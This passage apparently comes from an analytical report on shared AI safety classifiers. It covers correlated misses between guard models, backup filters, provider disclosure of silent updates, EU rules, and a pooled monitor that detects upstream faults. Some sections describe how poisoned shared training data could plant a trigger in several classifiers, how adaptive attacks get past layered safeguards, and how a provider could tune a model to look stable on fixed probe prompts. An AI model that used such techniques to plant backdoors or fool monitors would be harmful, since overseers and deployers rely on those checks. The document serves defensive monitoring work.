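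| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | H | Share of the best system's errors that the other two also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 | 54% |
| Speech (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 | 59% |
| Speech (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |
| Reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |
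| Reviews (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 | 50% |

H varies widely, largely because it can go much higher when errors are rare. The last column is easier to compare. Across all 11 datasets it ranged from about 13% to 67% and was usually around half. A customer who bought all three systems would still have had no correct answer for about half of the items the best one got wrong.

Updates did little to reduce these shared failures. When Amazon improved its sentiment system between 2020 and 2021, the update fixed 78 errors that all three systems had made on one dataset, but created 78 new shared errors. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, items that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of those that could have improved but only 10% of the gain. If safety classifiers behave similarly, a more accurate version will mostly fix errors that a backup would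 have caught.

The difficulty of the inputs explains some of the overlap in failures. Toups and colleagues also compared two models and two dermatologists on photographs of skin lesions. The models failed together about as often as chance would predict on photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, and more often on those that both got wrong. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', so human reviewers may not be an independent check on a classifier either. Toups and colleagues could not test whether the commercial systems shared data or components, because the companies published too little about them.

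### What sharing buys

One well-funded classifier may still protect people better than 200 poor ones. Suppose that without a shared classifier, each deployer could afford only one with 70% recall, like the weaker backup considered earlier. Each would miss 1,500 harmful messages a day instead of 500. Now suppose that the shared classifier sometimes fails completely and passes all 5,000, while the cheap ones never do. If it fails on a share d of days, its average number of misses is

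500(1 − d) + 5,000d,

which stays below 1,500 as long as d is less than 22%. The shared classifier would have to fail on more than one day in five to be worse on average. A deployer that cares only about its own users should therefore usually accept the shared classifier, but a regulator or the provider also has to consider a day on which 200 filters stop working at once.

Peng and Garg report in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (NeurIPS 2024) that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms sharing a hiring algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms using separate, less accurate methods. That result depends on firms competing for the same people. Applications don't compete to block messages, so the result is not a reason to prefer poor separate classifiers to a good shared one.

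Peng and Garg extend the model to many firms. Each applicant has a true value v, but a firm sees only an estimate, v + X, where X is a random error. In a monoculture, every firm sees the same estimate. Otherwise, each firm makes its own, and the applicant gets a job if the highest estimate is above the firms' common cutoff. If there are many firms and extreme errors are rare, nearly everyone's highest estimate exceeds their true value by about the same amount, so the firms hire almost exactly the best applicants. In a monoculture, one low estimate can keep a good applicant out of every firm.

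But monoculture also has benefits in this model. More applicants get the job they most want, and applicants who apply to many firms gain less of an advantage over those who apply to few. The second benefit carries over to safety filters, because an attacker who tries ten applications, like a job seeker who applies to ten firms, has more chances to succeed when each one judges separately.

In the model, monoculture doesn't change the total number of people without a job, because the firms have a fixed number of places to fill. This result also doesn't carry over to safety filters, which have no quota, so a faulty filter can block everyone or nobody.

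### The chance that two classifiers both miss

A deployer that accepts the shared classifier can add a different one to catch its misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let P be the share of harmful messages that both classifiers miss. If they fail independently, P is p₁p₂. The correlation φ measures how far P departs from this. It is 0 for independent classifiers and 1 for classifiers that always miss the same messages:

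φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging this gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to safeguards around a language model:

P = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful messages and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful messages get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 1% + 0.5 × (10% × 90%) = 5.5%.

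The next table applies the formula to the running example. The deployer blocks a message if either classifier flags it, and the two classifiers' false positives are as strongly correlated as their misses.

| Correlation | Harmful messages that both miss | Harmful messages admitted a day | Harmless messages blocked a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50 | 19,800 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 163 | 17,300 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 275 | 14,900 |
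| 1 | 10% | 500 | 9,950 |

An independent second classifier would stop 450 of the 500 harmful messages that the first one misses each day, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would stop 225. The correlated classifier would also block fewer additional harmless messages, because many of its false alarms are on messages the first classifier already blocks.

A low correlation can be misleading when the miss rates differ. In Hu's tests, WildGuard missed 11% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. Even if ShieldGemma missed every item that WildGuard did, φ would be only 0.35, because ShieldGemma would also miss many others. The highest possible value, if p₁ is the smaller rate, is

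φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

A deployer should therefore compare a measured correlation with this maximum instead of with 1.

Classifiers that have nothing in common can still be correlated, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose nine-tenths of harmful messages are easy and each classifier misses 5% of them. The other tenth are hard, and each classifier misses 55%. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if the two fail independently within each group, the share that both miss is

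0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%,

which is a correlation of 0.25. Buying from a different provider does nothing to remove this part of the overlap.

### Programs and models built separately

Software engineers tested the same idea 40 years ago, hoping to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They produced 27 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million random test cases.

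Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight versions failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, each on 1% of the tests (more than any of them did), the chance of eight or more failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. In a conclusion that Ganssle quotes in a blog post on embedded software, they rejected at the 99% confidence level the hypothesis that versions of this program fail independently. Some supporters of the voting method disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson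 accuse them of misdescribing it. The result shows that extra versions can help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, but a vote may still be more reliable than one program.

Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and a test of matching résumés to jobs. When two models both answered a question wrongly on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

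On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, with no publicly stated connection between them. A deployer that picks the two most accurate classifiers may therefore get two that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

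This measure does not apply directly to safety classifiers, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. A deployer needs to know how often both classifiers are wrong at once, which Kim and colleagues' main results do not measure. Kim and colleagues also found that when one language model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A deployer that uses a language model to label its samples may overrate its classifier for the same reason.

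### Measurements on safety filters

No published study appears to have measured how often two dedicated guard models miss the same harmful messages. Several papers from 2026 come close.

The most informative study is Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tests filters that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as delete a database. Yang ran a set of 174 text-matching rules and four general-purpose language models (three Claude models and GPT-5.5) on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which the filters should have blocked. The results for two pairs of filters are below, counting an action sent to a human as caught.

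| Pair | Miss rates | Both miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Failures in the first pair had a correlation of about 0.43, so the second model caught only half of the first one's misses. The rules and the language model failed almost independently. The other pairs showed the same difference, including those that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model, so using models from two companies did not remove the overlap.

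Yang also found that a filter's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other filters. The study first counted referrals to a human as misses. On that count, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no dangerous action that any three of the language models had all missed. The original rules caught 17 to 28 of the actions that three models had all missed, depending on which three, while a fourth model caught 0 to 13. When referrals counted as catches, the original rules lost most of their advantage over a fourth model.

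The rules' failures may not be nearly independent of the models' in every setting. The developers had tuned the rules on one of Yang's three collections and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the third, which came from outside, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, and their failures were about midway between independence and complete overlap with the models'. The attacks also weren't adapted to the filters, and an attacker who knows the rules can write attacks that avoid them. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between the models' failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

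Alotaibi and Ahmed did study an attacker who adapts. They put seven safeguards, including one guard model, around a language model and tested which kinds of harmful request could get past each. The requests that got through did not clearly differ more between any two safeguards than between two repeated attacks on the unprotected model. Much of this overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. But the attacker used a different message against each safeguard, so the overlap doesn't measure how often one message gets past two safeguards at once. Calculating the whole system's performance from separate tests was also unreliable, so a deployer that combines filters should test the combination. The calculation predicted a refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests, but the system actually refused 83%.

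Some studies compare guard models without measuring shared errors. *LongGuard* sorted 15 of them by how they fail on long texts. WildGuard and ShieldGemma both performed badly, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard performed well, so it would be a better backup than ShieldGemma for a deployer that uses WildGuard on long documents. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with each other than with Llama Guard. The two may share errors, or only a broader idea of what is harmful.

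Deployers can also compare the models' base models and training data, which *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists for several guards. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and one version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 both start from Llama 3.1. The first three generations of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma all used the public dataset HH-RLHF, along with each company's own data. A deployer that pairs Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma therefore has two providers and two base models but some of the same training examples.

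Overlap in training data matters most for poisoning. If an attacker corrupts one provider's private data, a classifier from another provider is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. But if both providers use a public dataset that the attacker has corrupted, both classifiers may learn the trigger, in which case comparing their verdicts will not reveal the poisoning. *TRACE* lists only in-house data for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, so a deployer cannot check them for overlap.

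### Estimating the correlation from labels

A deployer can run both classifiers on messages that people have labelled harmful and count the four possible results, without waiting for a published figure. Here is an invented example with 400 harmful messages.

| | Second catches | Second misses |
|---|---|---|
| First catches | 342 | 18 |
| First misses | 18 | 22 |

Each classifier misses 40 messages, or 10%, and both miss 22, or 5.5%. The correlation is

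φ = (342 × 22 − 18 × 18) / √(360 × 40 × 360 × 40) = 0.5.

If the two were independent, the deployer would expect them to share about four misses instead of 22. Under Fisher's exact test, which Yang uses, the probability of an overlap this large arising by chance is negligible. The size of the overlap is less certain, because with 400 messages the true share that both miss could be between about 3.5% and 8%.

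The bottom row of the table is the most useful for choosing a second classifier. Of the 40 messages that the first classifier missed, the second caught 18, or 45%, although it catches 90% of harmful messages overall. A less accurate candidate that caught 25 of the 40 would be a better addition, if its false positives were acceptable. But overall recall matters more for a backup that takes over when the main classifier is switched off, because it screens every message alone.

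The source of the harmful messages can badly bias the estimate. The easiest harmful messages for a deployer to collect are those that at least one classifier flagged and a reviewer confirmed, but this sample leaves out every message that both classifiers missed. In the example, the deployer would see 378 of the 400 messages and no shared misses, and would calculate a correlation of −0.05. Counting disagreements between the classifiers also leaves out shared misses.

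A common shortcut makes the same mistake. If the classifiers were independent, the deployer could estimate how many messages both missed by multiplying the two single misses and dividing by the number that both caught:

18 × 18 / 342 = 0.9.

It would conclude that the classifiers together had missed about one harmful message, when they had missed 22.

The deployer therefore needs harmful messages that it found without either classifier. A random sample of traffic is the fairest source, but it takes a lot of labeling. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, the two classifiers together would miss 275 harmful messages a day among about 980,000 that neither flags, so finding ten of them would take about 36,000 labels. User reports, past investigations and attacks written by the deployer's own testers take less work, but they over-represent some kinds of harm. The deployer should count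 the four results separately for each source. If it has enough messages, it should also count them separately for each subject and language, because two classifiers may be nearly independent on English threats and still miss almost the same messages in Thai.

### Shared filters that broke for everyone

Two classifiers can fail together by misjudging the same messages, but they can also both break on the same day. Labels from ordinary days can't be used to predict the second kind of failure.

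On January 31, 2009, Google's search engine warned users that almost every site on the web might harm their computers. Google kept a list of addresses known to install malicious software and marked them in its search results. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reported that Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, blamed "human error". Someone had entered "/" as an address in an update to the list that Google released that morning, and according to her statement in eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch*, the software matched it to every address on the web.

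The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) traced the faulty entry to StopBadware, a non-profit that worked with Google on the list. iTnews' *Google glitch puts surfers in a quandary* reports that StopBadware's leader denied this, and Mayer described the update as Google's own in her statement. The warnings appeared between 6:30 and 7:25 a.m. Pacific time. Google released its updates in stages, and each user saw the warnings for about 40 minutes. All the stages must therefore have started within about 15 minutes of one another, which left almost no time to notice the fault in the first group and protect the rest.

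On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. The customers had installed CrowdStrike's software to protect their computers by detecting attacks. Unlike Google's mistake, which only produced wrong verdicts, this fault stopped the computers from working.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has had a fault in a filter much more like the safety classifiers discussed here. In *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), the company reported "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" in its service for screening messages to AI applications at 16:31 UTC on October 27, 2026. Three minutes later it said that it was working on a fix. In those first updates, Cloudflare did not give the cause or the number of customers affected, or say whether the affected messages went through unscreened.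 That would depend partly on how each customer had set up its application.

An earlier fault at Cloudflare lasted far longer. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026), two of the detections it uses to identify automated traffic began causing problems for some customers before April 1, 2026. The company disabled them in May and gradually restored them from May 18. Google's error was obvious within minutes because it affected everyone, but a fault that affects only some customers of a shared filter can continue for weeks.

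Two filters with different names can also depend on the same company. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025) describes the firewall's unsafe-content moderation as "Built with Llama". A deployer that added Llama Guard as a backup would have had two filters based on Meta's models. When a fault disrupted Cloudflare's network in November 2025, OpenAI reported a full outage of ChatGPT and its APIs, according to the news site TechInformed. A deployer that screened messages with Cloudflare and kept OpenAI's moderation service in reserve might have lost both at once, even if the two classifiers had never made the same mistake.

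A backup that doesn't depend on the failed provider can still be overwhelmed. If all 200 deployers in the running example chose the same backup, it would receive up to 200 million extra messages on the day the shared classifier failed. A deployer can avoid this by keeping a downloaded classifier on its own machines, with enough capacity for its full traffic.

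## Who should do the detecting

If a shared classifier starts to flag every message about one drug, all 200 deployers in the running example have the same fault, but each sees only its own flags and may spend days checking its own settings. The provider could find the cause faster, but it may not know that anything is wrong because it doesn't see which flags the deployers' reviewers overturn.

### The provider, the deployer or a pool

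The provider has the weights and the training data, so it can run checks that customers of a hosted service can't. It also knows when it last made a change, and it can repair a hosted classifier for every customer at once. But if someone has poisoned its training data, it may be testing the classifier on examples from the same corrupted source. It also has a commercial reason to keep quiet about faults. If customers download the classifier, the provider doesn't see their traffic and can't replace the copies already in use.

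The deployer knows its own policy and traffic, and its users are the ones harmed when the classifier is wrong. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, which leaves the deployer to judge whether a classification was right.

Deployers also receive appeals, which can suggest that they are removing more harmless posts. Davy gives an example from Meta's figures in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, so Meta was probably removing more harmless posts. Davy could not calculate what share of the removals were wrong, because many people don't appeal.

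A pooled monitor would collect results from many deployers, who could run it together or pay a third party to run it. It would have far more labels than any one deployer and wouldn't have to rely on the provider's account of events. It could not inspect a hosted classifier's weights or repair the classifier, so the provider would still have to act on the findings.

### What model providers disclose

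Deployers could leave more of the detecting to providers if providers reliably announced changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether they do. A *silent update* is a change that materially affects what users experience but the provider does not publicly disclose. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts, even if the language model behind it stays the same.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. The scores are for general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

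The scorecard's 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, reproducibility, whether the chatbot and the API use the same version, whether safety results specify the version tested, and whether outsiders can monitor the model. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8.

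| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives versions distinct names | 9 |
| Publishes a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Reports changes in behaviour as well as launches | 3 or 4 |
| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms | 3 |
| Reports changes that affect safety | 2 |
| States which version each alias points to | 2 |
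| Names the exact version behind its safety results | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it tested | 0 |

The paper gives two different figures for changes in behaviour, three and four. One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. A low score means only that an outsider could not find the information; the company may still keep records.

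These gaps matter because providers change models without renaming them. DeepSeek's changelog lists ten releases in 19 months under the name deepseek-chat. The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it, because Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own API does not.

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria that applied only to hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so better disclosure is technically possible. A customer still has to trust Replicate to report the hash of the model it is actually running.

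Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure:

- A *capability trigger* applies when a change substantially alters a model's test results or refusals, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider must then repeat its full evaluation.
- A *drift trigger* applies when the answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a limit. The provider must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the model, such as a classifier or a routing rule. The provider must disclose the change in a log within a fixed time.

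The component trigger would help deployers of safety classifiers most, because any update would set it off, however small its effect. Deployers would still have to test each update themselves, and a provider can't disclose a backdoor that it doesn't know about. The proposal mainly concerns hosted services, because anyone can modify a downloaded model.

A provider could also tune its model to keep its behavior stable on the fixed prompts while it changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders keep some of them secret. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith. Six of the nine companies either ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses in terms that might cover benchmarking.

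### What classifier providers disclose

OpenAI and Mistral give their moderation models dated names, but a "version" of an Amazon guardrail is a snapshot of the customer's own configuration, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*. The page does not guarantee that the underlying classifier stays the same. Amazon offers two tiers, Classic and Standard, so that customers can choose when to adopt new behaviour. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists not having retested thresholds on Standard as one reason to stay on Classic.

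*Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025), a post by a developer who uses Azure's filter, describes a prompt containing an incident report that the filter flagged for self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently, although Donoher had not changed the prompt, the model or the settings. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the filter has no public changelog and that Microsoft does not always announce updates individually.

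Other companies show that such notices are feasible. Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant to businesses, announced that it would release an update to its toxicity filter to three groups of customers on separate dates, April 20, 22 and 24 (Merchia, *Minor ML Update*, 2026). The company said only that moderation had become more reliable and consistent, and gave no error rates.

Published performance figures don't help much either. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) claims that the service helps block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is the best case, and the announcement gives no false positive rate, so a deployer can't work out how the filter would affect its own traffic. OpenAI's figures for each category also lack false positive rates, and they come from samples of public data.

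No provider of a hosted safety classifier appears to publish both a full history of changes and current error rates at the thresholds its customers use. Some publish incident notices, as Cloudflare did when its topic detection failed, but a provider can only report a fault it has noticed.

### What the law requires

No law or technical standard in force appears to require providers of safety classifiers to publish version histories or error rates, or to announce ordinary updates, though three European Union laws come close.

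Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms and other intermediaries to report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The duty falls on the deployer, not the classifier's supplier, and most small firms are exempt. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the Act doesn't define "accuracy" or specify which data to measure it on. They add that the share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when harm is rare, as the running example showed.

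Davy calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". The first reports in a common, machine-readable format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The common format makes platforms easier to compare, but an annual report comes too late to warn anyone about a fault that began last week.

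The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, a broad class of software and hardware. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities (NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). According to the law firm Freshfields, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. A backdoor that attackers are using might qualify, but it is unclear whether a hosted classifier counts as a product under the Act. Even if it does, a miscalibrated score probably wouldn't qualify.

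The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain kinds of media. Freshfields notes that models limited to narrow tasks are excluded, which probably leaves out most dedicated classifiers. It is less clear whether guard models built on general language models are excluded.

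### What pooling gains

Suppose each of the 200 deployers has people check 100 flagged messages. For a share p measured on n labels, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

In the running example, 31% of flags are correct, and one deployer's estimate of that share has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the deployers' messages are comparable, they can pool their 20,000 labels, which reduces the standard error by a factor of √200, or about 14, to 0.33 points.

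The fault that flags every message about one drug lowers the share of correct flags from 31.1% to 29.1%. One deployer with 100 labels would not notice this drop, because it is less than half the standard error of that deployer's estimate. When deployers pool their labels, the drop is six times the standard error.

Pooling helps even more with misses because they are much rarer. One deployer would need about 49,000 labels to find 25 misses, but 200 deployers sharing the work would need only about 245 each.

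Pooling may even expose a trigger. Suppose attackers use it 20 times a day at every deployer, and each deployer labels 100 random passed messages a day. One deployer would find a triggered message about every 16 months. Together, the deployers would find about 12 a month, among some 300 ordinary misses. Twelve messages with the same odd phrase are much easier to notice than one. If attackers use the trigger at only one deployer, though, pooling won't find it any sooner.

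The calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent. If all the deployers label with the same language model, its mistakes won't average out. The pooled figure also describes the average deployer, so it may be wrong for one with unusual traffic.

### Telling an upstream fault from a local one

Pooling also shows where a fault lies, which a single deployer often can't tell. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Lee (2026) reports that Azure's filter had stopped blocking harmless Korean questions about the news as highly violent and begun passing them as low severity. Lee, who works at LG Electronics, asked whether the classifier had improved or become less sensitive. Microsoft's case summary a week later covered filter settings but not whether the classifier had changed. If other deployers had been sending the same questions, their results would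 have shown whether the change affected only Lee's deployment.

A monitor can separate the two cases by splitting each deployer's change into a common part and its own part:

1. Each deployer i reports dᵢ, the change in its error figure since an agreed starting date.
2. The monitor takes the median of all the dᵢ. This is the common part, c.
3. It subtracts c from each dᵢ. What remains is the deployer's own part.

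In this invented example, five deployers each review 700 flags a week. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of flags that reviewers overturn.

| Deployer | Change after a bad update | Own part | Change after a local fault at D | Own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +17 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +20 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | +18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +15 | −3 | +18 | +18 |
| E | +19 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
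| **Common part** | **+18** | | **0** | |

The bad update raises everyone's figure by about 18 points, so the fault is probably upstream. In the second case, the common part is zero, so D should check its own traffic and settings. The average would have been +3.2, which would wrongly suggest a small fault at every deployer.

The median is slightly less precise than the average. Its standard error is about

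1.25 · s / √k,

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and k is the number of deployers. With 200 deployers and 100 flags each before and after, s is about 6.5 points from chance alone and the standard error is 0.58. The drug fault's two-point shift is still more than three times that.

A shift at all deployers may have a cause other than a faulty classifier, such as a news event that changes what their users talk about. To check, the deployers can all send the classifier the same fixed set of probe messages.

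| Where errors rise | Fixed messages now score differently | Fixed messages score the same |
|---|---|---|
| At all deployers | The provider probably changed the classifier or its servers | Traffic or the labelling method probably changed everywhere, or the fault is too narrow for the fixed messages |
| At one deployer | It probably uses a different version, region or setting | Its own traffic, policy or reviewers probably changed |

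If errors rise at some deployers but not others, the monitor should group the deployers by classifier version, region, cloud platform and language. A fault in a staged update, for example, would appear first at the deployers that received the update first.

### Objections to a pooled monitor

Deployers have different policies and users, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Comparing changes in those rates avoids most of this problem, because a deployer that always overturns many flags can still report whether the share it overturns has risen. Deployers with the same settings are easiest to compare. A large company could start with its own accounts, since AWS now lets a central team enforce one guardrail across all of them.

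Differences in traffic still make narrow faults hard to detect. If only ten of the 200 deployers get questions about the drug, the average shift across the pool falls from 2 points to 0.1, and the median barely moves. The monitor would have to count flags by subject to find the fault.

Users have not agreed to let their messages circulate among 200 companies, but for most purposes the monitor needs only counts. Deployers can also hide their individual counts from the monitor. Each pair of deployers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. The monitor then can't take a median of individual results. Deployers could instead hide their counts within groups of ten, and the monitor could take the median of the 20 group averages, but ten dishonest deployers in ten different groups could distort half of those averages.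 It is harder to search for a shared trigger privately, because someone has to compare the text of missed messages.

A deployer might also send false reports, by mistake or to harm the provider, and an attacker could join the pool to hide a fault. If 20 of the 200 deployers each exaggerated by 50 points, the average would move by five points but the median by only about one. A one-point change in the median would not hide a large fault, but it could hide half of the drug fault's shift. The monitor can also check reports against each other. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does this with Instagram's disclosures under the Digital Services Act, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting. The monitor could also test deployers by having them label a few messages whose correct labels it already knows.

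The most serious objection is that the monitor would become another shared dependency. If all 200 applications switched to their fallbacks whenever it raised an alarm, one false alarm could disrupt them all, and an attacker might try to cause one. The monitor should therefore only send warnings and leave each deployer to decide what to do. It should also report on days when it finds nothing, so that deployers notice if it stops working. Each deployer needs to keep its own simple alerts, such as one that goes off after a day without flags, and some fixed messages that it never shares. If an attacker obtained the pool's list and trained a classifier to behave normally on those messages, the private ones could still expose it.
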